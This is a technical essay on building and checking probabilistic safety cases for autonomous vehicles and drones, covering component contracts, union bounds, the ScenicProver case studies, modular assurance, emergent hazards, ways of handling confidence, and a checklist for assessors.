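Merging the failure limit and the confidence in it into one "probability of safety" hides what happens if the limit is wrong. If an assessor treats the 95% as a degree of belief, there is a 5% chance that the failure probability exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the claim does not limit by how much. In the worst case, the taxi would fail every time if the limit were wrong, so the overall chance of failure would be about 5%, a hundred times the stated limit.

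The bound loosens as the number of contracts grows:

| Contracts | System claim if each has 10⁻⁴ at 99% | What each needs for a system claim of 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% | Tests without failure, per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ at 99% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% | 10⁻⁴ at 99% | 46,000 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻³ at 80% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 99.75% | 240,000 |
| 100 | 10⁻² at 0% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 99.95% | 1.5 million |

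The first row also gives the number of tests needed to test the whole system directly, since the whole system is a single item with a single limit. If tests are the only evidence, contracts therefore require more testing. Five sets of 46,000 component tests support the same claim as 6,000 tests of the complete taxi, because each test of the taxi exercises all five components at once. Contracts save effort when engineers can prove some of them, test components much more cheaply than vehicles, or reuse evidence they already have.

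The union bound does not account for redundancy. If a camera and a lidar each miss 0.28% of pedestrians, then without further evidence the bound shows only that both miss the same pedestrian at most 0.28% of the time. The safety case should therefore treat the pair as one component, with a single perception contract that states a measured joint miss rate. Bensalem and colleagues similarly advise that an average error rate is enough for perception only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. They recommend making the claim about the current input instead when engineers expect a correlation.

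The taxi in the earlier fault tree was allowed to fail to stop on at most 10⁻⁵ of the occasions when a pedestrian stepped out. If five contracts share that allowance equally, each can fail on at most two occasions in a million. Showing this by testing at 99% confidence would take 2.3 million occasions per contract.

### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that carries out this kind of calculation and records where each figure came from. An engineer describes the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random driving or flying scenarios, and gives each component a contract. The evidence for a contract can be simulated tests, proofs that the program Lean 4 can check, or assumptions that the engineer states openly. The tool combines components with the union bound, so two contracts that hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂ hold together with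 probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The tool multiplies confidences, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption matters little at high confidence. Two results at 99.9% confidence combine to 99.8001% by multiplication and 99.8% by the union bound, which doesn't require independence.

Most of the benefit comes from splitting the operating conditions. If engineers can prove a contract for some conditions, the tool counts those conditions as successes and spends all the simulation time on the rest. Vin and colleagues tried this in two case studies:

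| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead | Stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the ground, and approach them when far away |
| Conditions covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Success probability after 8 hours, baseline | At least 91.55% | At least 99.61% |
| Success probability after 8 hours, with proofs | At least 94.59% | At least 99.81% |
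| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The braking system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed in clear weather, but the camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate. Vin and colleagues proved this and tested the remaining conditions. The version with proofs gave a better result after 15 minutes than the baseline did after eight hours. They also assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%, which lowers both results by one percentage point.

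The drone result is easier to interpret. Neither version recorded a failure, so the upper limit on the failure probability is about 6.9 divided by the number of runs (the rule of three, adapted to 99.9% confidence). The baseline had 1,752 runs, which gives a limit of 0.39%. The version with proofs had only 1,738 simulated runs, but these counted as 3,718 once the tool added the proven conditions, which gives a limit of 0.19%.

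That reduction is useful but modest compared with what the strictest targets require. To reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with the same 1,738 simulated runs, the proof would have to cover all but 0.025% of the operating conditions.

The braking result is less secure. According to the published assurance case, the baseline tested whether perception stayed accurate to within 0.1 metres, not whether the whole system met its requirement. This test is stricter, because a car can stop in time despite a larger error. A direct test of the 5-metre rule might have produced a better baseline.

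The run counts also conflict. The baseline failed in 220 of 3,594 completed runs, or 6.1%. In the conditions without a proof, the other version failed in 197 of 3,643, or 5.4%. If the proven third of conditions never produced a failure, the rate over all conditions should have been about 3.6%, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors did not always meet the guarantees the proof assumed. A few hundred simulated runs in the proven conditions would settle the question.

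Neither case study included a trained network. Vin and colleagues simulated the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, and simulated the drone's position sensors in a similar way. They state that the results hold only for the simulated system. The studies are good evidence that a tool can keep track of such an argument, but they provide no evidence that a real detector would meet its contract.

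The braking design includes a simple filter that overrides the ordinary speed controller and brakes fully if the car ahead seems too close. Vin and colleagues proved the filter's contract, so the ordinary controller didn't need one. Zheng and colleagues recommend verified fallbacks of this kind more widely. Such a filter would help with real learned components because it leaves fewer of them to include in the sum, though it still depends on perception for the distance to the car ahead.

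Lean checks every proof, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but had the AI coding agent Claude Code write the drone proofs in a few minutes.

### Safety cases in modules

Contracts also let engineers divide the safety case into modules. The survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) describes how Kelly, and later Despotou and Kelly, divided safety arguments by the criteria designers use to divide a system's architecture. The brake supplier can then maintain the brake module, and the carmaker needs only that module's contract.

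Contracts are useful for learned components mainly because these components change often. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers need not verify the whole system again if a retrained detector meets the old contract. This holds only if the contract included everything that other components relied on. For example, a contract that limits only the miss rate would not rule out longer runs of misses. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) makes the underlying point that confidence in a conclusion depends on the validity of the inference as well as on the premises.

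A contract can limit such patterns directly. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues use limits like this for control software that sometimes finishes its calculations late. They require the software to meet at least m of any k successive deadlines, or never to miss more than a set number in a row, and then calculate how far the vehicle can stray from its ideal path under that limit. A detector's contract could likewise require it to find a pedestrian in, for instance, at least 6 of any 12 successive images.

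Modules also assume that the component in service is the one the developer tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. They have generative AI mainly in mind, but a carmaker that buys its perception software faces the same problem. Its contract with the supplier should therefore name the version and require notice of any change.

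### Accidents in which every part meets its specification

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system that arises from interactions between its parts, so an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs normally produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The most likely explanation for the loss is that the software treated this signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. Bensalem and colleagues raise a similar concern about learned components, and want engineers to analyse and test the whole system as well as studying its AI components separately.

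Contracts can describe interactions between components when engineers write down the assumptions involved. The lander's software assumed that a signal from the legs meant touchdown. If someone had written this assumption down, an engineer could have looked for a component that guaranteed it and found none, because the legs' specification allowed false signals. But an engineer who thinks the signal's meaning is obvious may never write the assumption down.

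A hazard that nobody specified is a harder test. Suppose a crowd walks in front of the taxi as it crosses a tram line on a busy street. Perception detects the people, the planner commands a stop, and the brakes hold the taxi on the tracks until a tram hits it. All five components meet their contracts. The union bound for pedestrian collisions is still correct, but it has no term for tram collisions, and running ten times as many tests of the five components would not add one.

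Once somebody has thought of the tram, a single contract can forbid the planner to enter the tracks until there is room on the far side. Contracts can therefore express the interaction, as their defenders say, but Leveson is right that they do not reveal it. The hazard analysis in the *STPA Handbook* gives engineers a better chance of finding it. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long. Asking whether braking for too long could cause harm should lead someone to consider where the taxi might be stopped.

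Any unlisted hazards need their own term in the sum, and only experience with the whole system can put a statistical limit on that term. If pedestrians step out once every ten hours, the five contracts limit pedestrian collisions to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Suppose the taxis have driven 60,000 hours without harm from any unlisted hazard. By the rule of three, the rate of such harm is also below 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the total is at most 10⁻⁴ per hour at 90% confidence. Lowering the limit on unlisted hazards to 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours, the same as testing the whole system directly to that level.

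### Treating doubt in the argument

Statistical confidence accounts for the chance that a test gave a misleading result by bad luck, but not for an unrealistic simulator, wrong labels or an incomplete list of hazards. To address these doubts, researchers have proposed monitoring the assumptions while the system runs, attaching a measure of uncertainty to each claim, or keeping a record of specific objections.

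**Confidence composition.** A safety proof holds only while its assumptions are true. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each assumption a monitor that continually estimates the probability that it is true, and combines the estimates into one figure for the whole proof. The paper compares several ways of combining them, including multiplication and a weighted average.

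Averaging the monitors' outputs can overestimate the chance that all their assumptions hold. If one monitor outputs 0.9 and another outputs 0.1, an equally weighted average is 0.5, but the chance that both assumptions hold cannot exceed 0.1. Multiplying the outputs gives 0.09 but relies on a form of independence.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated hill-climbing car and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each had two monitored assumptions. When at least one was false, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%, so the assumptions were informative about safety. Their main measure was the average gap between the predicted chance of a safe outcome and how often one occurred:

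| Prediction | Hill-climbing car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor only | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |

The product was the best of these in both cases, though only just for the underwater vehicle. In its worst range of predictions, it still overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. The theoretical guarantee is weaker still, allowing the product to be 25 points too high even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated. An estimate with errors this large is useful for deciding when to slow down or hand over to a fallback, but it cannot support a claim about failures as rare as 10⁻⁴.

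Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd apply subjective logic, the calculus behind CUBICS, to the claims in a safety argument. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the aim is to collect doubts about the model, the data and the environment, and to trace them through the argument to its main claim. Herd and colleagues describe earlier work that applied this approach to safety contracts and considered separately whether a contract's assumptions are sufficient and how well the system copes.

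This approach shows where evidence is missing. Suppose a planner has passed 998 tests and the brakes have passed 8, all without a failure. With a neutral starting assumption, the estimated success probabilities are 0.999 and 0.9, and their product is about 0.90. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the lack of brake tests, so the engineer knows to test the brakes next. However, the brake estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Researchers are still working out what such combined figures mean, for example in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026).

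**Assurance 2.0.** Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby put more weight on a safety case's reasoning than on its numbers. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they restrict arguments to five kinds of building block and prefer steps in which the premises logically guarantee the conclusion. Developers must also record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and how they answered them. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence, so they consider the positive case, the objections to it and the doubts that remain. They allow probabilities for the positive case, but only once the argument is sound.

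The three approaches would treat the same doubt differently. Suppose the brake contract covers wet roads, but the supplier tested only on dry ones. With confidence composition, a monitor would estimate the probability that the road is dry, and the taxi could slow down when that probability fell. In subjective logic, the engineer would raise the uncertainty of the brake contract, which would make the main claim less certain too. Under Assurance 2.0, the missing wet-road tests would be a defeater, and the developer would have to run the tests or openly accept the doubt.

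*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute figure for confidence in a whole safety case. It still uses Assurance 2.0, because comparisons between cases may help with decisions about deployment.

Even comparing the combined confidence of two cases can mislead, because the figure tends to fall as a case is divided into more claims. If one developer divides a case into 5 claims and another divides the same case into 50, and each claim has 99% confidence, multiplication gives 95% for the first and 61% for the second. The more detailed case may still be the better one, since its extra claims may address doubts that the other developer never examined.

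Counting the answered objections does not show how much confidence a safety case deserves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that gives the number of resolved defeaters (objections to the case) out of the total, and notes that the measure does not define how much confidence each one adds. With a score of 18 out of 20, the two unresolved defeaters could be about formatting, or they could be about the tram and the downhill slope.

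The most defensible practice is to calculate confidence only from data, as with the tested contracts, and to state other doubts in words. Herd and colleagues report that industrial safety cases already combine statistics for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. An assessor cannot check a figure such as "90% confident that the hazard list is complete", but can find gaps in the search from a record of who looked for hazards and how.

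### Checks for an assessor

1. **The claim.** Ask for the system's failure probability, its unit, the operating conditions and the confidence as four separate items. Check that the component figures use the same unit and conditions.
2. **The assumptions.** For every assumption, name the component, person or organisation that guarantees it. Compare units, reference points and time limits on both sides of each boundary.
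3. **The arithmetic.** Add up the failure probabilities, then separately add up the chances that each limit is wrong. Wherever the developer has multiplied probabilities, ask for data on joint failures.
4. **The proven conditions.** Run some tests where the developer relied on a proof or a supplier's guarantee. A single failure there shows that something in the argument is false.
5. **Shared evidence.** Look for contracts that depend on the same simulator, labels or test recordings, since one mistake could invalidate them all.
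6. **The missing hazard.** Ask people from outside the project to describe an accident in which every contract holds.
7. **The whole system.** Compare the calculated limit with system tests. If the limit is 5 failures in 10,000 occasions and the tests produce 15, the argument is almost certainly wrong.
8. **Open doubts.** Read the unresolved objections before the confidence figure, and find out who accepted each one and why.
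9. **Changes.** Check which events reopen the case, such as retraining, a new supplier version or a new city, and which contracts engineers must then test again.
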